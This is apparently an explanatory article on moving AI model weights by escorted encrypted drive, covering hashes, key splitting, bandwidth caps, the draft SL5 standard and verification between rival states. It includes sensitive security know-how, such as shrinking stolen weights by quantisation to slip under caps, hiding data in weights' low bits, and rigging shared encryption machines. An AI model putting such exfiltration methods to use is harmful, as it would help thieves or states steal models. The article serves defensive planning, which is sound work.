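# Escorted Physical Transport of AI Model Weights Between Training and Deployment Sites

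## What is being moved and who takes part

Escorted physical transport moves a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model from one data centre to another without sending it over a network. Staff at the first site copy the model onto an encrypted drive, people carry the drive to the second site under guard, and staff there load the model onto their own machines. In the strictest version, called dual-nation custody, two governments hold the drive jointly. Each sends escorts, keeps part of the decryption key and runs its own monitoring, so neither can hold, open or move the drive without the other.

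The cargo is the model's weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. A large language model consists of these weights and a much shorter description, the architecture, of how a computer should combine them. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run the model. A copy of the weights is moved from the training site, the data centre that produced them, to the deployment site, the data centre that runs the model.

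### Why a copy is worth stealing

Training a leading model costs far more than running one. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, in addition to the training data and algorithmic work that went into each. A thief with the weights can skip all of that and, according to RAND, needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. The estimated cost of running the model is less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that such models process). More people in a company need to know the architecture than the weights, a single engineer can remember it, and an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights.

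The thief also gets a model that nobody supervises. A developer that serves a model from its own machines can log requests and close accounts, but it can't do either with a stolen copy. The model may be worth even more to a state. The main case in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a laboratory close to automating AI research, whose best model is worth more as a researcher than as a product. A rival government with a copy of that model would gain a research workforce.

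A thief can copy model weights and leave the owner's files intact, so a drive can arrive on time and undamaged after somebody has read every byte of it. Weight files run to terabytes but are trivial to copy for anyone with unthrottled access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (May 2025). When data-centre equipment is hijacked, by contrast, the owners soon know that something is missing. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* reports that $38 million of gear disappeared in a single incident in Reno in 2026, and that thieves rammed the escort cars in a few recent heists.

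Getting the drive back therefore does not undo a leak. In 2024, RAND counted one case, and perhaps a second, in which a leading model had leaked and could not be recalled. Guarding the drive also protects only one copy of the weights. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights are sometimes still stored on the laptops of a laboratory's researchers, but expected this to become less common.

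### Hashes, encryption and keys

A hash is a short value that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte hash from a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the sender records the model file's hash before departure and the receiver calculates it again on arrival, a match shows that the file is the same, but not whether anyone else read it on the way.

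Encryption prevents unauthorized reading of a file by scrambling it with a secret number, the key. Without the key, the result looks like random data. AES-256, a standard method, uses a 32-byte key that an attacker cannot feasibly find by trial and error. Once the weights are encrypted, only the key has to stay secret, rather than the whole file. Someone who steals the encrypted drive can use the model only if they also get a copy of the key.

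For that reason, the parties may divide the key so that each holds a share that is useless without the other required shares. But this protects the drive only while it stays encrypted. Chips must work on the decrypted weights to run the model, so protection at the deployment site depends on the hardware and on who has access to it.

### The procedure and the people in it

The sender is the organisation that runs the training site, and the receiver is the one that runs the deployment site. Escorts travel with the drive under two-person integrity, a rule that nobody is ever alone with it. Key holders each guard one key share. It makes sense to keep escorts and key holders separate, since a person with both the drive and enough of the key could open it on the road. When governments are involved, the state where a site stands is its host state, and the other party to the agreement, the partner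 state, sends inspectors to watch the work.

From beginning to end the procedure has nine steps:

1. **Decide.** The parties choose between a carried drive and a network link.
2. **Prepare.** The sender assembles the exact files of one version of the model and records their hash.
3. **Encrypt.** The sender encrypts the files, writes the result to the carrier drive and records a hash of the encrypted version too.
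4. **Divide the key.** The parties split the decryption key and give each key holder a share.
5. **Seal.** Staff lock the drive in a container and attach tamper-indicating seals, which are there to show that someone opened it and do little to prevent it.
6. **Escort.** The escorts carry the container and log every handover. The log forms the chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held the drive, when, where and in what condition.
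7. **Check.** The receiver and the inspectors examine the seals and the log, then compare the hash of the encrypted files with the sender's.
8. **Load.** The key holders supply their shares, and machines at the deployment site decrypt the weights and load them.
9. **Erase.** Staff wipe or destroy the drive and account for any temporary copies.

Only the sixth step happens on the road. At every other step, the drive or the weights are inside an organisation's building, among its own staff and machines. Much of the subject's difficulty comes from those steps.

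### Three settings

How much of this apparatus a transfer needs depends on who distrusts whom.

In the simplest case, a company moves weights between two of its own sites. It employs both the sender and the receiver, so it can hold the whole key itself, discipline the people involved and inspect both sites at any time. Its concerns are outsiders and insiders, meaning people who misuse their authorised access. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues addresses this case and would require encrypted physical media for large transfers between a company's most protected computer rooms.

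Sometimes a developer delivers a model to a host or customer that it does not fully trust. RAND calls this on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model independently, and lists it as one of five environments where weights need protection. Even if the developer controls the whole journey, it may lose control on arrival because the customer's administrators run the machines. Escorts cannot prevent this, so developers look to confidential computing, a family of hardware features meant to keep data hidden from the operator of the machine that processes it. Irregular, a security company, has published a white paper with the developer Anthropic on running models this way. The developer and customer at least have a contract, and often share a legal system in which to enforce it.

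Two rival states acting under an agreement have much less to rely on. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) focus on how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement, and they assume that the cheats would be well-resourced governments. In that setting, the suspected thief may be the host state itself, taking the weights for a covert project (a hidden programme to develop or run AI in breach of the agreement). The host state also controls the police, roads and power supply around its site.

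Scher and Thiergart find it promising to use strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre, and then to monitor that data centre closely. This would help because monitoring how a model is used only works if the monitors know of every copy. An escorted drive is a planned exception, since a complete copy exists outside any monitored building during the journey. Afterwards, both states have to be satisfied that there is still only one copy at each end. Scher and Thiergart also call computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order", so the sites at either end cannot be assumed trustworthy.

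### The running example

A single case will serve for all the steps that follow. A model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers among its weights), and each takes up 16 bits. Eight bits make a byte, so the weights occupy

1,000,000,000,000 × 16 ÷ 8 = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB).

A developer trained the model in State A, and a data centre in State B will run it. Each state is the host state at the site on its own territory and the partner state at the other site. Both states monitor both sites, and neither may have a copy of the weights that the other does not monitor. This rule applies to State A even though the model was trained there.

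The example's 2 TB model is a realistic size. RAND cited an estimate that put GPT-4's weights in the terabytes, and expected frontier models, the most capable of their time, to grow substantially. It also expected their size to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. That is reasonable for copying over a network, where terabytes take time to send and show up in traffic records, but size is a much weaker safeguard when data is carried on drives. TechRadar's *No AI GPU, no problem*, relaying a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report, described four Chinese technology workers who flew to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each and 4.8 petabytes of data between them. The drives held training data rather than weights, but they averaged 80 TB each, forty times the size of the example model. At an assumed reading speed of 2 gigabytes per second, a thief could copy the full 2 TB in about 17 minutes,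 and the key that decrypts it is only 32 bytes.

### How strong an attacker

Discussions of weight security usually use a scale from RAND that defines five security levels by which attackers a system could likely stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker the system can likely thwart | Some of RAND's measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Encrypting weights on a best-effort basis; access logs |
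| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Encryption in transit; all keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access; approval by several people for sensitive actions |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Hardware limits on the rate at which data can leave; no personal devices near the weights |
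| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most cyber-capable institutions | The level that the draft standard of Thiergart and colleagues sets out to specify |

SL5 attackers differ from SL4 attackers in how highly they prioritize the target, as well as in skill. RAND's SL4 attacker can mount more than a hundred such operations a year. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues describe the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on one target with a budget of up to $1 billion. SL5 is the appropriate level for the running example because the parties are states and the target is a frontier model.

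The scale has limits that matter for transport between states. RAND offers its lists of measures as a starting point, not a complete standard, and most of its analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government working in secret. RAND warns that security will be significantly harder for organisations in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil. In the running example, each site is in a country that might try to steal the weights, so a site that met SL5 against foreign spies might still be vulnerable to its own host state.

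### How real the practice is

The closest documented case was in the United States. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Joshua Keating, April 2026) reports that an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The weights were for installation on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that August that o3 was running on Venado, which had by then moved to a classified network.

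In this case, a developer made a delivery to a friendly customer within a single country. It shows that a company has carried a frontier model's weights by hand under armed guard. Vox gives no details about encryption, who held the keys, or any custody record, so the case doesn't show how well the rest of the procedure works.

Beyond that, there are mainly drafts and proposals. Thiergart and colleagues' standard is a preliminary version 0.1 from a task force that wants AI laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 buildings for running trained models. According to the report, proven technologies are enough to build them today, but it recommends beginning detailed design and prototyping. Some components are further along. In April 2026 the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, published *TCG Storage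 Feature Set* (2026), a specification for multiparty authorisation of the key that encrypts a storage device.

No transfer of frontier weights under dual-nation custody appears in the public record as of October 2026, though two governments that had made one would have good reason to keep it quiet. The two-state procedure is for now a design, assembled from draft standards, proposals for verifying agreements, and long practice with other guarded goods.

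## Deciding between a carried drive and a network link

An ordinary fast network connection could deliver the example's 2 TB model in under half an hour, much faster than a courier. The draft SL5 standard makes the most developed case for using a courier anyway. Under that standard, the rooms that store the weights should have no fast outbound network connection, so the weights are carried out on a drive.

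### The air gap, the enclaves and the cap

Thiergart and colleagues published the draft in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI laboratories, data-centre operators and government specialists. They wrote it as additions to a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2026) has since put a talk about the draft on the agenda of a workshop on AI data-centre security, but that does not give the draft official standing.

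The draft assumes the SL5 attacker already described, with 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. Those experts are years ahead of the public state of the art and can use infrastructure and access that their state has built over decades. Such an attacker may well know of flaws in network equipment that the manufacturers have not found.

The design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any outside network. It can still span several cities, with encrypted links between the buildings. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, the only places where machines may work directly on protected weights. Training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and inference (running the model) happen there. Nobody may write and run code interactively in an enclave, and every program must be tested and cryptographically signed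 before it goes in.

Each weight enclave must fit inside one physical facility. A developer may have several enclaves at different sites but may not connect them directly by network. Hardware at the boundary also caps the rate at which data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues want traffic monitoring as well, but they include the cap in case monitoring fails, since an undetected attacker who controls machines inside the enclave still can't send data out faster than the hardware permits. Any transfer too big for the cap must go on encrypted physical media.

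The draft acknowledges that the cap only works if the model is much larger than the output its users need. A cap of 100 kilobits per second lets out 12,500 bytes a second. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that is about 3,000 tokens a second, or 60 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second each. That is enough for a research group but not for a public chatbot. The draft suggests ways to send less data, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or sending out only summaries of results. In the 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart still listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all at SL5.

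### What the cap does to a 2 TB file

Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits. Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the delivery time:

| Speed | Time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes |
| 370 Mbit/s | 12 hours |
| 26 Mbit/s | 1 week |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 5 years |

The two slowest speeds are examples of possible caps. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure and list the right threshold as an open question. They leave each organisation to choose a limit that suits the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

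A 12-hour journey with the drive matches a 370 Mbit/s connection. If preparation, sealing and checks stretch the whole delivery to three days, the equivalent speed falls to 62 Mbit/s, still far above any plausible cap. If the drive carries 80 TB, the same 12-hour journey matches a connection of about 15 Gbit/s, although the first byte still takes 12 hours to arrive.

A compromise cap of 26 Mbit/s would allow an authorised delivery in a week, which many customers could accept. It would also allow a thief to take the weights in a week, because the hardware only counts bits and cannot distinguish a delivery from a theft. Lifting the cap briefly for each delivery is no better, because it would require a switch that turns the protection off, and an attacker would have years to find a way to reach it. If the cap stays low at all times, the few large legitimate transfers need another route.

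The figures also somewhat overstate how long a theft would take. A thief could round each 16-bit parameter to 4 bits, which usually lowers a model's quality but leaves it useful. The file shrinks to 500 gigabytes (GB), and the time to smuggle it out falls to 46 days at 1 Mbit/s or 15 months at 100 kbit/s. The cap therefore has to be set for the smallest copy worth stealing. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also measures security by the time theft takes. It proposes checks on inference that would raise the time needed for covert theft from minutes and hours to days and years.

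### The drive as an exception

A carried drive bypasses the bandwidth cap. One trip can move as much data as a 100 kbit/s connection would in five years, so the port where staff write the drive is the enclave's largest outlet for data. Anyone who could use that port unobserved could write a second drive, and the cap would not stop them.

The port therefore needs controls at least as strict as the cap. The parties should approve each transfer separately, for one named version of the model and one identified drive, and never grant standing permission. The port should be physically unusable at all other times. Whoever tracks data leaving the enclave should record the drive in the same ledger as the network traffic. Otherwise, the ledger will show a few gigabytes for a month in which two terabytes left.

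The draft has little detail on any of this. Thiergart and colleagues want two authorised people to approve operations on weights, and they ask for "appropriate physical safeguards" for the media. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and unlike the NIST catalogue, it has no section on storage media. Thiergart and colleagues expect most controls from existing high-security standards to apply as well, so the section is probably missing because the draft is unfinished. For now, anyone who follows the rule about physical media has to take the procedure from elsewhere.

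### The case for the network

A network link removes the risk that a courier will be bribed, threatened or ambushed, or that a drive will be lost. If the hash doesn't match on arrival, the sender can transmit the file again the same morning instead of organising another journey. The costs are also mostly fixed, so once the parties have paid for the line and the equipment, each further delivery adds little expense.

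Thiergart and colleagues accept network links between buildings for the parts of the SL5 Network outside the enclaves, but require each link to have at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers. The first device encrypts the traffic, the second encrypts the result, and a matching pair at the far end reverses both steps. An attacker who knows a flaw in one supplier's product would still have to break the other layer. The idea comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which calls it the "Rule of Two".

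Both devices must also meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment. This requirement may be too weak, because *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that the standard did not explicitly have state attackers in scope. It calls for tougher specifications against physical tampering and cites estimates that developing that level of protection would take 18 months to four years. Governments and their contractors can already obtain encryptors that the NSA certifies to a higher standard, and Thiergart and colleagues would prefer those where a government is willing to help.

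The draft opens with three unresolved questions, one of which is whether all this is enough against a state. It calls for evidence on whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against such an attacker, even with several encryptors in series. That would be hard under the draft's own requirement that any enclave traffic leaving the protected area, encrypted or not, run through hardened conduit with alarms. A developer can lay and guard such conduit between neighbouring buildings, but not realistically between two countries.

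A permanent link also gives the attacker time. The encryptors run all year, so an intelligence service can keep studying them from a distance. It can also record the encrypted traffic from a cable without leaving a trace and store it until a key leaks or someone finds a flaw. An attacker who wants the drive has to get people to it during one particular journey.

Even very good encryptors do not solve the problem of the cap, because they protect against someone tapping the line, and the cap is there to stop someone inside the enclave. If a link can deliver the model in an afternoon, an insider or malicious software can use it to send the model out just as quickly.

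In the running example, the link would have a further weakness because the receiving encryptors would be in State B, which could copy the model from their decrypted output. To prevent this, the two states would have to encrypt the file itself under a divided key before sending it, as they would before writing it to a drive. Products for controlling the release of such a key are beginning to appear. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes one from OPAQUE, a security company, that keeps weights encrypted until the receiving machines prove that they meet conditions set by the developer. The method works the same way whether the file arrives over a network or on a drive.

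That suggests a hybrid, which the draft does not discuss. Staff could write the encrypted file to a drive inside the enclave, walk it to a separate machine in the same building, and send it from there over a fast link. At the receiving site, other staff would copy it to a second drive and carry that into the enclave. Neither enclave would need a fast connection, and nobody would need to fly. If the encryption is sound and the key is safe, a thief who copies the file on the way can't read the weights.

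The hybrid depends entirely on the key. Complete encrypted copies would exist on two networked machines and possibly in a foreign intelligence service's archive, and a single failure of the key would make every copy usable. Escorting a drive reduces the chance that anyone has a copy to decrypt. Two states that distrust each other have another reason to prefer a drive, because their inspectors can check that one object leaves the first site and one arrives at the second. To rule out copying over a cable, they would have to trust the equipment at both ends and everything between.

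### How often the drive has to travel

The number of journeys is the number of versions multiplied by the number of receiving sites. Under an international agreement, there could be few versions and few sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights in the data centre that trained it and perhaps a few others. A commercial developer, by contrast, has reasons to release a new fine-tuned version every few weeks and to use data centres close to customers on several continents.

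To put rough numbers on this, suppose that each delivery needs four escorts, two from each state, for three working days including the return trip. That makes 12 escort-days per delivery. With 220 working days in a year, the staffing comes out as follows:

| Pattern | Deliveries a year | Escort-days a year | Full-time escorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four releases to one site | 4 | 48 | Less than 1 |
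| Monthly versions to three sites | 36 | 432 | 2 |
| Weekly versions to ten sites | 520 | 6,240 | 28 |
| Daily exchange between two training sites | 730 | 8,760 | 40 |

Vehicles, aircraft, key holders and inspectors would add to these figures. But 40 salaries are small next to a training run that costs $100 million or more, so expense is unlikely to stop a developer from using couriers.

Procedure is a more serious limit. According to the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026), updating a model behind an air gap involves a signed release, a fresh security review and a custody log, where a cloud customer would change one setting. At 520 deliveries a year, staff and inspectors would go through this twice every working day, and people who repeat a procedure that often start to take shortcuts. More journeys also mean more risk. If one journey in a thousand ended in a serious loss of custody (an assumed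 rate, since nobody has a record to calculate one from), the annual risk would be 0.4% with four journeys and 41% with 520.

Delay can be the deciding factor. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw in a model that is already running at the deployment site, a corrected version could arrive over a network within the hour, while an escorted drive might take three days. Until the drive arrived, the site would have to go back to an earlier version, switch the model off, or find another way to manage the flaw.

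Carrying many versions on one large drive can reduce the number of trips. The deployment site can also do its own fine-tuning, which the draft permits inside an enclave, although the training data and code must then be brought into the enclave.

A third option is to send only what has changed. Developers often fine-tune a model by training a small set of additional parameters without changing the original ones. If these additions come to 1% of the model's size, they take up 20 GB and could be sent in under two days with a 1 Mbit/s cap, or about 19 days with a 100 kbit/s cap. They would have to travel through the wider SL5 Network, because enclaves have no direct connection, and they would use the sending enclave's entire outbound allowance during the transfer. A thief who intercepted them would still lack the base model.

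None of this makes carried drives practical for training that is spread over several sites. Machines training one model together normally combine their results, called gradients, after every step, and the gradients are about as large as the model. If a step took ten seconds, each site in the example would have to send 2 TB per step, or 1.6 terabits per second. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rule may make such training infeasible. They offer one speculative alternative, a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which the sites exchange gradients on physical media once a day. With a 12-hour journey, each site would either stand idle for half of every day or keep training with results that were half a day old. If the sites kept training, they would take 8,640 ten-second steps between exchanges. It is unknown whether a frontier model would train well with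 such infrequent exchanges.

Carrying drives is easy for up to a few dozen deliveries a year. Several hundred would require a permanent courier service and some tolerance for accidents. Carrying is impossible when sites need each other's results within seconds.

### RAND's inference data centres

Building a deployment site that seldom changes helps keep the number of journeys low. RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference data centres goes in this direction by fixing the software, limiting connectivity and physical access, and removing every feature not needed to run a trained model. Strict partitions divide the system, and data diodes, which let data through only one way, control flows. The design also calls for mathematical proof that the protocols linking the partitions behave as intended. RAND accepts that these restrictions rule out most ordinary uses and recommends the data centres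 for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

RAND's summary of the design does not specify how the weights get into the building or how a new version replaces an old one. A related set of slides, Comer and Young's *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), describes a special-purpose data centre with fixed software, no networking, few people on site and restricted physical inputs. Comer works at RAND, but the slides may not describe the same design. In a building with no network at all, the weights would have to be brought in on a drive or already installed in the machines.

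According to tianpan.co, the alternative to encrypted media for getting weights into an isolated site is a one-way diode. An inward-pointing diode at the deployment site could admit a 2 TB file at full speed while letting nothing out by the same path. The receiving machines couldn't request missing data, so the sender would have to include enough redundancy to repair errors, and staff would have to confirm the hash through another channel. The training site would still need a fast outbound connection, which the cap exists to prevent.

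### Choosing

Most weight transfers today do not face an SL5 attacker. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders, which a developer could introduce in six to 12 months. An encrypted link is usually the sensible choice for a company that is aiming for SL3 and moving weights between its own buildings. The running example has a state attacker, a capped enclave, one receiving site and few releases, all of which favour the drive.

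| Condition | Favours a carried drive | Favours a network link |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest likely attacker | A state that gives the model top priority | Organised criminals |
| Cap at the training site | So low that 2 TB would take months | None, or high enough for a timely delivery |
| Deliveries per year | Up to a few dozen | Hundreds |
| What has to move | All the weights | Small additions that fit under the cap |
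| Acceptable delay | Days | Minutes or hours |
| Training across several sites | At most a daily exchange, still speculative | Results combined at every step |
| Relationship between the ends | Rival states that want to count copies | One company that controls both sites |
| Confidence in the encryptors | At least one party doubts them | Both parties accept them |

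## Preparing and encrypting the copy at the training site

Once the parties have chosen a drive, staff at the training site must turn files on a working computer system into a single object that both sides can identify and count. The work can be done in an afternoon, but mistakes tend to be discovered days later in another country, where nobody present can explain them.

### Freezing the model and listing its files

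A training run regularly saves its state as a checkpoint so that a crash does not waste weeks of work. The sender picks one checkpoint and makes it read-only. A full checkpoint includes data the deployment site does not need, namely higher-precision copies of the weights and running averages for calculating the next training update. In a common set-up, these take up another 12 bytes per parameter, which would bring the example model from 2 TB to 14 TB. Staff should leave them out because they require a larger drive and would help a thief continue training the model.

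The sender then writes a manifest, which lists the name, exact size and hash of every file. In the example, it might cover 400 weight files of 5 GB each, a configuration file that describes the architecture, and the table that converts text into tokens. If the drive contains anything not listed in the manifest, the transfer should stop. Some common formats for model files can contain code that runs when a machine opens them. A format that holds only numbers and a plain header keeps such untested code out of an enclave that accepts only signed programs.

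A RAND list of controls for model weights recommends verifying them with checksums, hashes and digital signatures. A checksum catches accidental damage, but an attacker can easily alter a file without changing its checksum. A cryptographic hash also catches deliberate changes, if the receiver has the correct hash to compare it with. If the manifest of hashes travels only on the drive, someone who replaces the files can replace the manifest too. The sender therefore signs the manifest, and each state's inspectors take their own copy of it by a separate route.

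### Commitments and hash trees

A signed hash of the model also works as a cryptographic commitment, a value that ties the sender to one file without revealing it. The sender gives the partner the signed hash now. If the partner or a machine that both sides trust later gets access to the file, either can recompute the hash to check whether the file is the same one.

A spy who has what might be a stolen copy could hash it and compare the result with a bare hash of the file to learn whether the copy is genuine. To prevent this, the sender can add a long random number to the file before hashing and keep that number secret until the check.

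*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses this idea in a proposed scheme for verifying compliance with rules on AI training. Each chip would occasionally save the part of the weights in its memory and store a hash of that part where an inspector could find it. The inspector could then demand the original data and use the hash to detect any substitute.

With a single hash for the whole file, the partner has to read all 2 TB to check anything. With a hash tree, the partner can check small pieces. The sender divides the file into two million blocks of 1 megabyte (MB) and hashes each one. The sender then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single 32-byte value, called the root, remains. The root is the commitment to the whole file.

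To check one block, the partner needs that block and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree below the root, a total of 21 hashes or 672 bytes. The partner hashes the block, combines the result with the first neighbouring hash, hashes again, and repeats this at each level up to the root. If the final hash equals the root, the block belongs to the committed file at that position.

### What a sample can find

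Suppose that 1% of the blocks differ from the committed file and the partner checks 300 blocks chosen at random. Each check has a 99% chance of missing the difference, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95%.

The partner must choose the blocks after receiving the root, and the sender must not be able to predict the choice. Otherwise the sender could make sure those 300 blocks were correct.

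| Share of blocks that differ | Random blocks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| A single block out of two million | 1.9 million |

Shavit uses the same arithmetic to calculate how many chips inspectors should examine to catch a forbidden training run. The formula replaces the share of altered blocks with the share of an owner's chips that took part in the run, multiplied by the chance that a chip saved a snapshot. If an owner has 100,000 chips, a 90% chance of detecting a run the size of GPT-3's within 30 days would require 24,300 chip inspections a year. The same chance of detecting a much larger run, projected for a model with a trillion parameters, would require only 60.

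Sampling is therefore good at detecting a substitute model, in which nearly every block would differ, but poor at detecting a small edit, such as a hidden flaw that might change only a few blocks. Reading the whole file at 2 GB/s takes about 17 minutes and detects any change, so there is little reason to sample at the training site. Sampling is more useful for spot checks on a model already in service, or where the partner may see only a tiny part of the weights (300 blocks are 0.015% of the example model).

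### Choosing the drive and the encryption

A drive sold as 2 TB is too small for a 2 TB model, because the manifest and the data used to detect tampering also need space. Data-centre drives commonly hold 3.84 TB, which leaves 1.84 TB beyond the model, enough for three extra copies compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Staff should fill the unused space with random-looking data generated from a number that both sides know, then hash the whole drive.

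There are two basic ways to encrypt the contents. One is to use a self-encrypting drive, in which a chip encrypts everything on its way to storage. RAND's list recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights. It is fast, and the key for the stored data can stay inside the device. But the weights enter the drive in readable form, so their protection depends on a chip and built-in software that the parties can hardly inspect. In 2018, researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands reported that they could read several popular self-encrypting drives without the password. Some of those drives checked the password but did not use it to protect the key.

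With software encryption, a separate machine encrypts the files before they reach the drive. Both parties can read the program's source code and build it themselves, and a compromised drive receives only encrypted data. The encryption machine becomes the weak point instead of the drive, because its memory holds both the key and the readable weights.

Many disk-encryption products hide data without reliably detecting changes to it. An authenticated mode such as AES-GCM adds a short tag to each block, and decryption fails if anyone has altered the block. The encryption program should also tie each tag to the block's position, so that decryption fails if anyone rearranges valid blocks. For two million blocks, 16-byte tags add 32 MB.

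The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme requires two independent layers of encryption when commercial products protect stored classified data. One permitted design encrypts files in software and stores them on a self-encrypting drive. Each layer needs its own key, preferably generated from a separate source of random numbers, because a faulty generator that supplied both keys would undermine both layers. The layers protect a drive only while it is locked.

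| Choice | What the parties must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-encrypting drive | The drive's chip and built-in software | Readable weights enter a device that is hard to inspect |
| Software encryption | The encryption machine and its program | The key and the weights share one machine's memory |
| Two independent layers | At least one of the two | More keys to manage; losing either makes the drive unreadable |

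Two layers of encryption suit a transfer between rival states particularly well. State A can choose the inner layer and State B the outer one, so a flaw that either government has hidden in its own product is not enough to open the drive. The parties must still decide how to divide the keys.

Thiergart and colleagues require two layers of encryption for network links but not for carried drives. For anything other than network encryptors, they defer to existing frameworks, including a US rulebook for national security systems that calls for FIPS-validated cryptography wherever a component supports it. A developer following the draft would therefore buy a validated drive, but the draft doesn't specify what level of validation the drive needs.

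### What a FIPS certificate covers

FIPS 140-3 validation applies to a cryptographic module, the defined hardware or software that does the encrypting. An accredited laboratory checks that the module's approved algorithms produce correct results, that the module tests itself, and that it handles keys and users as the standard requires. The standard has four security levels, which are unrelated to RAND's SL1 to SL5. At Level 3, a hardware module's casing must resist intrusion, and the module must erase unprotected keys if someone opens a removable cover.

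The module's validation certificate covers a particular version of a design. It does not show that the unit in use matches that design, or that staff have switched on the validated settings. The testing laboratory does not promise to find every flaw or a carefully hidden backdoor. The test also excludes software outside the module. If another program supplies the wrong file, a validated module will still encrypt it, and that program may keep a copy of the right one.

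A buyer should treat validation as a way to exclude badly made products. It doesn't show whether State B can trust a device that State A bought.

### Writing and checking the drive

The encryption machine should have no network connection and no permanent storage beyond what it needs to boot. It reads one block of the model into memory, hashes it, encrypts it and writes the result to the drive before reading the next. Copying the whole model to the machine first would create a temporary copy that staff would later have to find and erase. Hashing and encrypting the same block in memory also prevents anyone from changing a file between the two operations.

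Thiergart and colleagues would put all equipment that handles weights in a shielded room that radio signals cannot escape, with a filtered power supply to hide the machines' electrical activity. Two people must approve an operation on the weights, and at least one of them must hold the highest of the draft's five clearance levels.

After writing, staff read the drive back, because a successful write command does not prove that the data is there. They also decrypt it once as a trial while the machine still has the key. At an assumed 2 GB/s throughout, the work takes a little over an hour and a half:

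| Operation | Data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the frozen files for the manifest | 2 TB | 17 minutes |
| Hash again, encrypt and write | 2 TB | 17 minutes |
| Fill the unused space | 1.84 TB | 15 minutes |
| Read back and hash the whole drive | 3.84 TB | 32 minutes |
| Decrypt as a trial and compare with the manifest | 2 TB | 17 minutes |

With a slower drive running at 500 MB/s, the same operations would take about six and a half hours, and staff might be tempted to skip the trial decryption. They shouldn't, because without it a faulty key would go unnoticed until the drive reached State B.

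### Proving the contents to the partner

For a transfer within one company, the sender's word and a matching hash are usually enough to confirm what is on the drive. In the running example, State B's inspectors must be satisfied that the drive holds only the declared model, but State A does not want the inspectors to see the weights until both states jointly control them at the deployment site.

The inspectors can easily attach the drive to their own reader and hash the encrypted contents, which reveals nothing useful about the model. But they can't tell what the encrypted data contains, so they wouldn't know if State A had sent an older, weaker model or one with a hidden flaw, or if an employee had added files for an accomplice abroad.

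Extra data can even be hidden inside the weights. Changing the last bit of each 16-bit weight would usually have little effect on a model's answers, and in a model with a trillion weights, those bits can hold 125 GB. The altered file would have the right size and format, and a manifest made afterwards would match it. Inspectors can rule this out only if they have a hash made before anyone could prepare the file for shipping, such as one from the day the two states tested the model.

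The chip logging that Shavit proposes could supply one. Each chip would pause at random moments to record hashes of its weights, so that the owner couldn't swap in false weights beforehand. The weights change at every training step, so a hash logged during training will rarely match the finished model. They stay fixed when the finished model is running, and Shavit considers that case comparatively straightforward. The exported files would have to use the same number format as the chips and divide the weights the same way, since any conversion changes the hashes. Many of the chips sold by 2023 lacked the security features needed for this logging.

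Given such a reference hash, the states still have to agree on what compares it with the contents of the drive.

The two states could use one encryption machine that both have inspected. It would read the weights, compare their hashes with the reference, and release only the encrypted data and the result of the comparison. State A needs to know that the machine does not leak the weights, and State B needs to know that it does not report a false match. Either state could sabotage the machine if left alone with it for an hour. To reduce this risk, they could buy ten identical machines, let State B choose one at random for the job, and have inspectors dismantle the other nine. If State A had rigged only one machine, that machine would have a 10% chance of being used. If it had rigged more, at least one would be among the nine dismantled. This assumes that the inspectors would recognise a rigged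 machine, which is doubtful if the change is inside a chip. Both sides could also miss a design flaw that all ten machines share.

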